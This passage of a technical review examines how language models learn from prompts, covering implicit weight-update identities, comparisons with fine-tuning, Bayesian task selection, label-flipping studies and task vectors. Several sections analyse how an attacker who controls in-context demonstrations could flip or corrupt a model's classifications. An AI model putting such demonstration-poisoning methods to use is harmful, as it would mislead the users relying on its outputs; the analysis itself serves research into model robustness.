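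$$L=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^\top W\phi(k_i),$$

where the $v_i$ are the values and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step adds $\frac{1}{D}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ to the dual model's weights. With suitable starting weights, its prediction for $q$ is then exactly the output of the softmax layer.

In this version, the training inputs are the keys and the labels are the values, which are transformed tokens and not the answers in the demonstrations. The total that the softmax divides by, $D$, changes with the query, although Ren and Liu call it a constant. For the two demonstrations in the earlier regression example, with keys 1 and 2, $D$ is about 424 for a query of 3 and about 10 for a query of 1 (counting only the demonstrations). The starting weights also contain the query's token. The dual model therefore needs a new training run for every query, much as the perceptron needs a new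 $\Delta W$. Ren and Liu stress that their gradient step trains the dual model and does not fine-tune the transformer. They also left out parts of a real transformer, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers.

### How little the identity assumes

As in the regression construction, the computer never calculates the update when it runs the model. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge how general their result is. The identity holds for any prompt, whether its demonstrations are correct, mislabelled or meaningless, and even for a network with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task.

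The proof doesn't require attention. It works for any layer that can take in a context, including a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, the successive implicit updates did not settle as the prompt got longer, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. They suggest that this is why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. If so, the difference comes from how the updates behave, since both kinds of network have them.

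Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, made the identity more general still. The original proof covered only the last token in the first block, and they extended it to every token in every block. Their formula is

$$\Delta W_i=\frac{W(g_i-f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2},$$

where $g_i$ is what the perceptron receives for token $i$ with the context in place, and $f$ is what it receives for the query alone. Each token needs its own change in each block. Their test model had five blocks and prompts of 51 tokens, so a single prompt corresponds to 255 changes of weights. The formula would work just as well if $g_i$ were a list of random numbers, because it can make any nonzero input act like any other.

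*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit update as one of several explanations of in-context learning, alongside gradient descent and Bayesian inference. But the identity is true whichever of the other explanations is right, so it doesn't really compete with them and can't be evidence for one over another.

### Extending it to current language models

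In most transformers, the attention output also takes a second route that skips the perceptron, and the block adds it to the perceptron's result. Changing $W$ has no effect on this route, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the perceptron's final bias, a list of numbers the perceptron adds to its output. This amounts to inserting the effect of the context by hand.

Models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that other weights can do the same job. An exact change exists if the weights at the start of the perceptron can make up for any change in its input and the weights at the end can shift its output by any amount. These conditions hold for Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral, and for models that divide the work among several perceptrons. An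 exact change may not exist if the block normalises the perceptron's output to a fixed scale that training cannot adjust, because the output then can't shift far enough. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real architecture has this problem.

They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights, using prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The procedure was:

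1. Run the model with the full prompt and record the output of every block.
2. Run it again without the prompt, and calculate for each block the change of weights that reproduces the recorded output.
3. Use the changed model to predict the next token.
4. Add that token to the context and start again with new changes.

With 32-bit numbers, the model with changed weights chose the same token as the original every time. In a common 16-bit format, it matched the original on 87.5% of tokens because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable formula raised this to 100%. Falcon-7B matched perfectly in both formats. The method also worked for a larger Gemma model when the prompt included an image.

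The identity therefore holds in real language models as well as toy ones. But the procedure cannot predict what a prompt will do, because its first step requires running the prompt through the model. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that being able to convert a context into weights does not mean the transformer runs this learning algorithm.

### One patch for many queries

A single change of weights can still approximate a context's effect on many queries. Dherin and colleagues calculate the exact change for each sample query, then look for the single change that reproduces the effects of all these changes with the least squared error. For the three queries in the table, that change is (5/3, 2/3). It gives results of about 5.33, 2.67 and 2.67 instead of 5, 3 and 3, so each is off by 1/3.

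They tried this "thought patch" on a one-block regression model with up to 100 sample queries. With few samples, the patch fitted those queries but did badly on others. As the number of samples grew, its error on 100 new queries fell towards its error on the samples.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the method to Gemma 3 1B. They went through the model layer by layer, adjusting the weights so that the model without the instruction behaved more like the model with it. Unlike an implicit update, the result is a real edit to the stored weights, and it stays there after the prompt is gone. The accuracies were:

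| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. A patch for rewriting toxic comments left 6.2% of them toxic, compared with 6.7% for the prompt, though its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the translation and capital-city results as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals. The dictionary patches also did much worse on questions worded differently from those used to make them. The original prompt would not necessarily have this problem, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

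## Whether pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent

The regression experiments show that a transformer can have weights that make it run gradient descent on its demonstrations. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish this hypothesis from the hypothesis that language models acquire such weights from ordinary text, and argue that evidence for one does little to support the other.

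"Gradient descent" also has two meanings in this debate. In the regression work, the network fits a small linear model to the demonstrations, and that model's weights exist only implicitly. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the bolder claim that demonstrations in a prompt affect a language model much as fine-tuning it on them would. Most published tests address this bolder claim, so a language model could fail them and still fit a small model internally.

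### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues start from linear attention, where the demonstrations in effect add a fixed matrix, the sum of the products of their values and keys. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, so they call the values "meta-gradients" and treat the added matrix as an implicit update.

So far the resemblance is only in form. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a value matrix that computes the error on each demonstration, but the algebra doesn't imply that a pretrained model's value matrix does the same. The claim about GPT therefore depends on experiments.

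Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment (SST2) or sorting news stories by topic (AGNews). They put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same examples. To keep the two procedures close, they trained the copy on each example only once, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only its key and value matrices. They then compared the two on four measures:

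| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | For reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, the share that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Changes in the attention layers' outputs (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention to the query's own text (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 with the model before fine-tuning |
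| Ranking of the training tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random rankings |

The high figures in the first row leave out everything the prompt did that fine-tuning did not. On SST2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt, so most of the prompt's effect had no counterpart in fine-tuning. A method that is right on 92.7% of all queries will tend to be right on most of any subset, so the prompt's score of 91.8% on the queries that fine-tuning corrected is unsurprising.

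A cosine similarity of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees between the two changes, where 90 degrees would mean no similarity. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But the similarity is still far below 1, the value it would have if the two procedures made the same change.

Dai and colleagues also built a new kind of attention by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by carrying over part of the earlier steps. The new attention raised average in-context accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as further support, but note that the change makes attention favour recent tokens. Earlier work had found that helpful for language modelling, so the improvement may have nothing to do with gradient descent.

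### The same scores from untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3B model and found problems with both the measures and the baselines.

One problem is that Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it had changed. This can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $(1,0,0)$, the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two additions are perpendicular, so their similarity ought to be 0. But both new outputs have length 2, and scaling them to length 1 before subtracting the original leaves

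$$\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\ 0\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(-\tfrac12,\ 0,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These have a cosine similarity of 1/4. The scaling shrank the original part of both outputs, so both seem to have moved away from it in the same direction. Deutch and colleagues derived the same figure for pairs of random updates of this size. The distortion is about 0.15 when the updates are as long as the original output, and it approaches 0.5 as they get longer. Without the scaling, the average similarity between the prompt's changes and those of fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

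The measure for attention weights had a different flaw. It compared the weights themselves, so the attention pattern that both versions started from could dominate the score. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the weights.

They then ran both corrected measures on models that had never been trained, and on models with trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) but random weights in between. Such models can't do in-context learning, so any similarity they show cannot come from a learning method acquired in training. Averaged over the five datasets in this comparison, the scores were:

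| | Trained model | Trained embeddings only | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the scores for attention outputs, which greatly weakens the original result. For attention weights, the trained model did better than both baselines on three of the five datasets. On SST5, a sentiment test with five labels, it scored 0.31, against 0.03 and 0.05 for the baselines. Deutch and colleagues therefore overstate their attention-weight findings when they say that untrained models score "at least as good" overall. Their comparison also omits AGNews, where the trained model had its highest score for attention weights, 0.50. Training seems to bring the two procedures somewhat closer in where they direct attention.

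### Which layers can affect which

Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural difference between prompting and fine-tuning, which they call layer causality. A model processes a prompt from the first layer to the last, so the demonstrations can affect the fifth layer only through the four layers before it. Fine-tuning measures the error at the model's output and passes it backwards, so the change to the fifth layer also depends on all the later layers.

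The regression constructions mostly avoid this problem because the gradient of a linear model is simple enough for a layer to calculate from its input tokens. The gradient needed to fine-tune a whole language model is far more complicated.

To see whether the backward flow of information explained the low scores, Deutch and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning without it:

1. Take an attention layer's output for one token and turn it directly into a prediction of the next token, as if the model ended at that layer.
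2. Calculate the loss of this prediction.
3. Change only that layer's weights to reduce the loss.
4. Do this for every layer, then go on to the next token.

They compared this variant and ordinary fine-tuning with in-context learning on all six datasets. The average similarities were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer variant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, scaled as in the original measure | 0.187 | 0.279 |
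| Attention outputs, unscaled | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention weights, original measure | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Attention weights, changes only | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The variant did better on both corrected measures for every dataset except AGNews. This fits the idea that a prompt acts on each layer separately, though an unscaled similarity of 0.167 is still low. The variant also changed the weights much more, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this alone raised the scores. They compared its results with those of untrained models under ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear how untrained models would score under the variant. That baseline matters because untrained models did well in the earlier comparison.

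### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues instead looked at sensitivity to order. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before taking a step, so their order makes no difference. A language model reads its prompt from left to right, and reordering the demonstrations can change its answer. An algorithm equivalent to in-context learning would have to be equally sensitive to order, which rules out full-batch gradient descent.

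Deutch and colleagues, replying to an early version of this argument, pointed out that it does not apply to gradient descent that updates on one example at a time, the kind Dai and colleagues had used. The corrupted regression data from earlier, (1, 2) and (2, −4), show the difference. Starting from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, a full-batch step moves the weight to −0.6 regardless of the order of the examples. With a separate step for each example, the weight ends at −0.68 if the corrupted example comes last and at −0.52 if it comes first.

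Shen and colleagues had anticipated this objection and tested such variants too. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned it on the same examples in each order, using full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights after each small group of examples) and Adam, a popular refinement of stochastic gradient descent. Reordering the prompt changed the output probabilities much more than reordering the training data did under any of the three methods. The results were similar for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

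However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the data, took measurements every 20 passes, and found that the order of the examples mattered less as training went on. Dai and colleagues compared a prompt with a single pass, where order should matter most. The experiment is therefore evidence that in-context learning doesn't resemble prolonged fine-tuning, but provides little evidence about whether it resembles a single pass.

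Order sensitivity is a bigger problem for the one-layer regression construction as a description of language models, because the layer sums the demonstrations' contributions and a sum is the same in any order. The more complicated construction by Akyürek and colleagues processes demonstrations one by one, so it allows for order effects.

### The weights and outputs of LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also checked whether a real model's weights resemble the constructed ones. At LLaMA-7B's size, the constructed key and query matrices would each be more than 99.99% zeros (all but 4,096 of about 67 million entries), and the value matrix would be about 75% zeros. The researchers counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B and found far fewer than the construction requires.

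This shows that LLaMA-7B doesn't contain those matrices, but many other matrices perform the same calculation. If a model stores its tokens in rotated coordinates, so that inputs and answers are mixed across all of them, the matrices for a gradient step will generally have almost no zeros. There is no reason to expect a language model to keep inputs and answers in separate coordinates, so sparsity is a poor test of whether the model uses gradient descent.

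Their observation about training has a similar weakness. GPT-J's weights kept changing between steps 310,000 and 380,000 of its training, while its in-context ability stayed about the same. They correctly conclude that in-context learning does not depend on one specific set of weights, but gradient descent need not depend on one either.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models' outputs. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one, two, four or eight examples from each of four datasets, and compared it with the original model given the same examples in its prompt. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next words the two versions shared, and how closely the probabilities of the shared words matched. The fine-tuned model's outputs differed from the prompted model's much more than the prompted model's outputs changed when the examples were reordered. The gap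 between fine-tuning and prompting was about the same across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

With a single example, some version of fine-tuning matched the prompt's accuracy on every dataset. But it was a different version each time, and the output probabilities still differed. With more examples, the prompted model improved faster. Fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to do well:

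| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, the accuracy with 512 examples is comparable to that of a prompt with a few. They suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and uses what it learned about that task in pretraining.

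The left-hand column also shows a weakness in the comparison. SST-2 and RTE have only two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the fine-tuned model did no better than that. It could do worse, because the researchers counted any word outside the two labels as wrong. They attribute the poor scores to overfitting, which is not surprising after 200 passes over eight examples. A badly overfitted model will differ from a prompted one for reasons largely unrelated to whether a prompt can act like a single well-chosen gradient step.

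Shen and colleagues also could not settle whether LLaMA-7B runs gradient descent on a small model hidden inside it. Nobody knows which weights would make up such a model, and trying every subset is not feasible. Guided by the regression papers, they tested the value matrix of one layer near the end and that of one layer in the middle. Fine-tuning either one left a similar gap. They acknowledged that the search was not exhaustive. The test was also indirect, because they trained these weights to predict the labels as text, while a hidden model might fit the internal representations of the demonstrations with a different loss. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

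### Learning more from surprising examples

Some evidence from pretrained models favours a weaker version of the claim. Gradient descent is error-driven, meaning it changes the weights more when the model's prediction is further off. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) looked for this property using a finding from the psychology of language.

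In English, "the nurse gave the visitor a map" and "the nurse gave a map to the visitor" mean the same thing, and each verb tends to appear more often in one of the two patterns. People who have just read one pattern are more likely to use it in their next sentence. The effect is stronger if the verb they read usually appears in the other pattern, and psychologists have argued that only error-driven learning can explain this.

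Zhou and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 on about 92,000 pairs of sentences. When they fine-tuned a model on the first sentence of a pair, surprising patterns had a larger effect on the second sentence than unsurprising ones, as gradient descent predicts. The same happened to varying degrees when they only put the first sentence in the prompt, and the difference was clearer in larger models.

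The result suggests that a prompted model responds to something like its own prediction error. It doesn't distinguish gradient descent from other ways of learning, such as Bayesian updating, that also predict bigger shifts after surprising evidence. The prompts also differed from ordinary few-shot prompts because they contained a sentence to imitate instead of labelled examples.

In a follow-up paper, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama 2 13B. They recorded the model's internal numbers after prompts with a given verb and pattern, averaged them into a "steering vector", and added this vector to the model when running it without the prompt. The model then favoured the same pattern as it would have with the prompt. The vectors also contained information about how surprising the pattern was, but this did not affect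 the model's output. Steering vectors capture only part of a prompt's effect, so the error-driven part could be elsewhere, but the researchers have not yet found it.

### Newer comparisons with fine-tuning

The models in the original dispute are now old, and researchers have since moved from comparing how prompting and fine-tuning work internally to comparing what a model can do after each. If a prompt worked like fine-tuning on the same text, the model should fail on the same questions in both cases.

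Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a case where pretrained language models clearly do not learn from prompts by gradient descent. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. When they then gave the fine-tuned model the description and asked for the name, it was almost always wrong. When they instead put the whole dataset in the prompt, Gemini was almost always right.

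The difference was smaller in their other tests. Prompting still did better at reversing statements when nonsense words replaced plausible names, and fine-tuning managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. When the researchers had a model spell out the implications of the training text and added these to the training data, fine-tuning matched or outperformed prompting. So the failure comes from what plain fine-tuning extracts from a text, not from a fixed limit on what weights can store.

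This is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt amounts to fine-tuning, at least for facts. A prompted model can still access the original sentence through attention, while a fine-tuned one has only its changed weights. The result is weaker evidence about few-shot classification, which Dai and colleagues studied, and it comes from one model.

Mishra and Khashabi, who had worked with Shen on the LLaMA study, returned to classification with Liu in *IA2* (2025). They used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights, fine-tuned each model on the same demonstrations they gave it in context, and compared the outputs of the attention layers in the two cases. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but diverged in the middle layers, where the researchers expect a model to process the demonstrations as a set.

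They then trained models to reproduce the attention outputs that the prompt had produced, before fine-tuning them in the usual way. With four examples from SST2, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 85.4% when the examples were in the prompt, 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.4% after the two-stage training. Like the patches that Mazzawi and colleagues made for Gemma, the new weights reproduce a prompt's effect across many queries, but ordinary gradient descent on the labels doesn't usually produce such weights.

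In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons conflict partly because researchers gave the two methods different numbers of examples, or fine-tuned for too few passes. They used artificial languages, in which strings of symbols follow a hidden grammar, so that no model could have seen the strings before. They tested whether 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights could tell a correct string from one with a single error.

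Fine-tuning worked better here. With enough examples, every fine-tuned model learned to make the distinction almost perfectly, while in-context results varied widely between models. The two methods did about equally well on related languages with slightly different grammars. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, because reversing a fact requires using a single statement flexibly, while learning a grammar requires many examples of the same patterns.

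Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Some agreement is expected because both methods start from the same pretrained model, so it may not reflect a common way of learning. Fine-tuning also typically needed several passes over the data to reach its best result, whereas repeating the examples in a prompt made the results worse.

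Some researchers still defend the gradient-descent view. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) applies it to prompts in which each example comes with a score. The paper proves that attention can combine such examples as a policy-gradient method would. Policy-gradient methods are a kind of gradient descent that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In the paper's experiments, several language models shifted their outputs towards the high-scoring examples and attended more to those examples. Any model that used the scores sensibly would probably do the same, so this is only weak evidence that the models use gradient descent.

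Security researchers also use this idea. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), which is about detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning that creates "a temporary, task-specific model". Most of the evidence is now against this description if it refers to the changes that fine-tuning on the same examples would make. It could instead refer to a small model that the network fits internally, as in the regression experiments. The comparisons with fine-tuning leave that possibility open, because they train the language model's own weights and would not detect a small internal model.

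## The view that prompts select a task the model already knows

Shen and colleagues favoured the main rival to the gradient-descent account, which holds that a prompted model recognises a task it learned in pretraining. If a model can already sort news stories by topic, the demonstrations only need to indicate that this is the task, which takes far fewer examples than learning it from scratch. If this view is right, malicious demonstrations could make a model switch to another task it knows but couldn't teach it a new one.

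### Inferring a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) states this idea mathematically. It starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can recognise biographies will predict the next word in them better, so pretraining favours this ability even if nobody intends to train it.

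In one example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". The model can infer the pattern the lines share, even though no real biography reads like this prompt.

Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept, $\theta$. With a finite list of concepts, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(\text{answer}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt}).$$

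This is an average of the answers each concept would give, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weights are proportional to $p(\theta)$, the concept's probability before the prompt (its prior), times $p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)$, the probability that the concept would produce the prompt.

The correct concept is hard to infer because a prompt contains jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that are improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the correct concept still becomes the most probable one as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that each demonstration gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes that text follows a simple statistical model, that the correct concept was among those in pretraining, and that the network has learned the distribution of its training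 text perfectly. It describes what such a network would predict but not how it would calculate the prediction.

To test the theory, they trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The networks learned in context, and did better with more and longer demonstrations. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention, did better than transformers, so in-context learning didn't depend on attention in this setting. It failed when the training documents all came from one concept, and also when the prompts followed new concepts, as expected if a prompt can only select what is already there. However, training on five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general, and GPT-3 was trained on vastly more.

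### What one false demonstration can do

The spam prompt shows how a prior limits an attacker. Suppose a model knows two tasks that fit the prompt. One is ordinary labelling, and the other is reversed labelling, in which spam is labelled "legitimate" and everything else is labelled "spam". The prior probability of the ordinary task is 99%, and under either task one label in ten is wrong.

A correct demonstration has a probability of 0.9 under the ordinary task and 0.1 under the reversed one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary task by nine. A false demonstration divides them by nine. With $c$ correct and $f$ false demonstrations, the odds are $99\times9^{c-f}$ to 1:

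| Correct demonstrations | False demonstrations | Odds for the ordinary task | Probability of the correct label for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 72,171 to 1 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 891 to 1 | 89.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 11 to 1 | 83.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 54.0% |
| 0 | 3 | 1 to 7.4 | 19.6% |

Changing one label out of three has almost no effect here. In the earlier regression example, one false answer out of two moved the prediction from 6 to −3.6.

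To make the false task more probable than the correct one, the attacker needs at least three more false demonstrations than correct ones. This number rises slowly with the prior. Even if the odds started at a million to one, seven more would be enough, so a prior offers little protection against someone who controls most of the prompt.

An attacker can also choose a false task that the correct demonstrations don't contradict. Suppose the model also knows a task in which messages about meetings are spam and all other messages get their ordinary labels. Correct demonstrations about watches and prizes fit this task and the ordinary one equally well. If the false task's prior is also about a hundredth of the ordinary task's, three meeting notes labelled "spam" can make it the more probable task, however many correct demonstrations about other mail the prompt contains.

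### Random labels and flipped labels

The best-known evidence for task selection comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations from each dataset. When they replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

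If the models had learned the tasks from the labels alone, random labels should have reduced their accuracy to chance. The Bayesian example predicts the actual result. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the correct and false demonstrations roughly cancel out and the prior determines the answer.

Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. When the models predicted labels in the usual way, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly convey what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how inputs and labels are laid out. If so, an attacker who could only swap labels would achieve little.

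But some effects were larger than the averages. With random labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored nearly 14 points lower on a dataset of financial news. With every label wrong, it scored nearly 10 points lower on average in classification. The result may also depend on having a short list of familiar labels. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J on tasks such as translating words or giving their opposites, and kept only the queries it answered correctly after ten good demonstrations. When they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, it got just 39.1% of those queries right.

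Flipping all the labels is a harder test than randomising them, because the demonstrations then consistently give the wrong answer. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), on six two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%.

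The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it reversed most of them. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed above 50%, and the GPT-3 models never fell clearly below it. An attacker who controlled all the demonstrations would therefore have found it easier to make the more capable models reverse their answers.

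Wei and colleagues also found that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, never did significantly worse than guessing when labels were flipped. They conclude that instruction tuning makes models rely more on what labels normally mean. But it can't reliably stop models from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) also reports that further fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored models' ability to follow flipped ones, although none of the tuning examples had flipped labels.

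Small models are also vulnerable to false demonstrations. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small language models never learned a reversed mapping. When all the demonstration labels were inverted, their answers matched the inverted label 51.6% of the time on IMDB film reviews and 52.6% on SST-2. This is about what random guessing would give, so the false demonstrations had made the models useless for the task without reversing their answers. That would be enough for an availability attack in the 2006 framework. The paper stresses that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but this is uninformative because it is defined as the share of answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible with only two labels.

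### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that both kinds of result are right because in-context learning combines two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, without using how they are paired. Task learning means learning a new mapping from the pairs.

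To separate them, they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets under three conditions:

- With correct labels, a model can use both abilities.
- With random labels, only task recognition can help.
- With abstract labels, such as 0 and 1 assigned afresh in each prompt and no instructions, only task learning can help.

With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points better than guessing after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved as they were given more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

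Differences in model size largely explain the disagreement over labels. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels widens in larger models.

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model learned arbitrary labels but did not follow flipped ones. The difference would be explained if a model has no strong prior about whether 0 stands for praise or criticism but a very strong one about the word "positive". Attackers should therefore find it easier to corrupt tasks that use invented categories, such as a company's internal ticket codes, than tasks whose labels have familiar meanings.

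Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning may be an advanced form of recognition. A model could have a general skill of matching symbols to categories and recognise when a prompt requires it. If "task" can mean something this general, the claim that prompts only select known tasks becomes very hard to refute, and it no longer implies any limit on what an attacker can make the model do. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how broad the list of tasks is, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already on the list. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) makes a similar point about theories of how people learn causes.

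Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Task vectors and function vectors

If a prompt selects a task, the model should contain some record of which one it selected. In 2023, two groups independently found something like this. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the following procedure:

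1. Run the model on the demonstrations, followed by an unrelated dummy query and an arrow.
2. Save the list of numbers that represents the final arrow at a layer around the middle of the model. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations.
4. At the same layer, replace the arrow's numbers with the task vector, and let the model finish.

Inserting the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning across 18 simple tasks and several models with up to 30 billion weights. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The same vector worked for different queries, and the experiment could have failed. This makes the finding more substantial than the rank-one identity, which needs a new change of weights for each query and holds for any network, trained or not.

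Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers rely mostly on the vector, even when they have access to the demonstrations.

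Todd and colleagues traced similar information to individual attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with good demonstrations, then inserted this average into runs where the demonstrations had shuffled answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head was passing on information about the task. In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and added their average outputs together to get a "function vector". They then added this vector to the model's internal numbers while it processed a new prompt. Average accuracy on six tasks was:

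| | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

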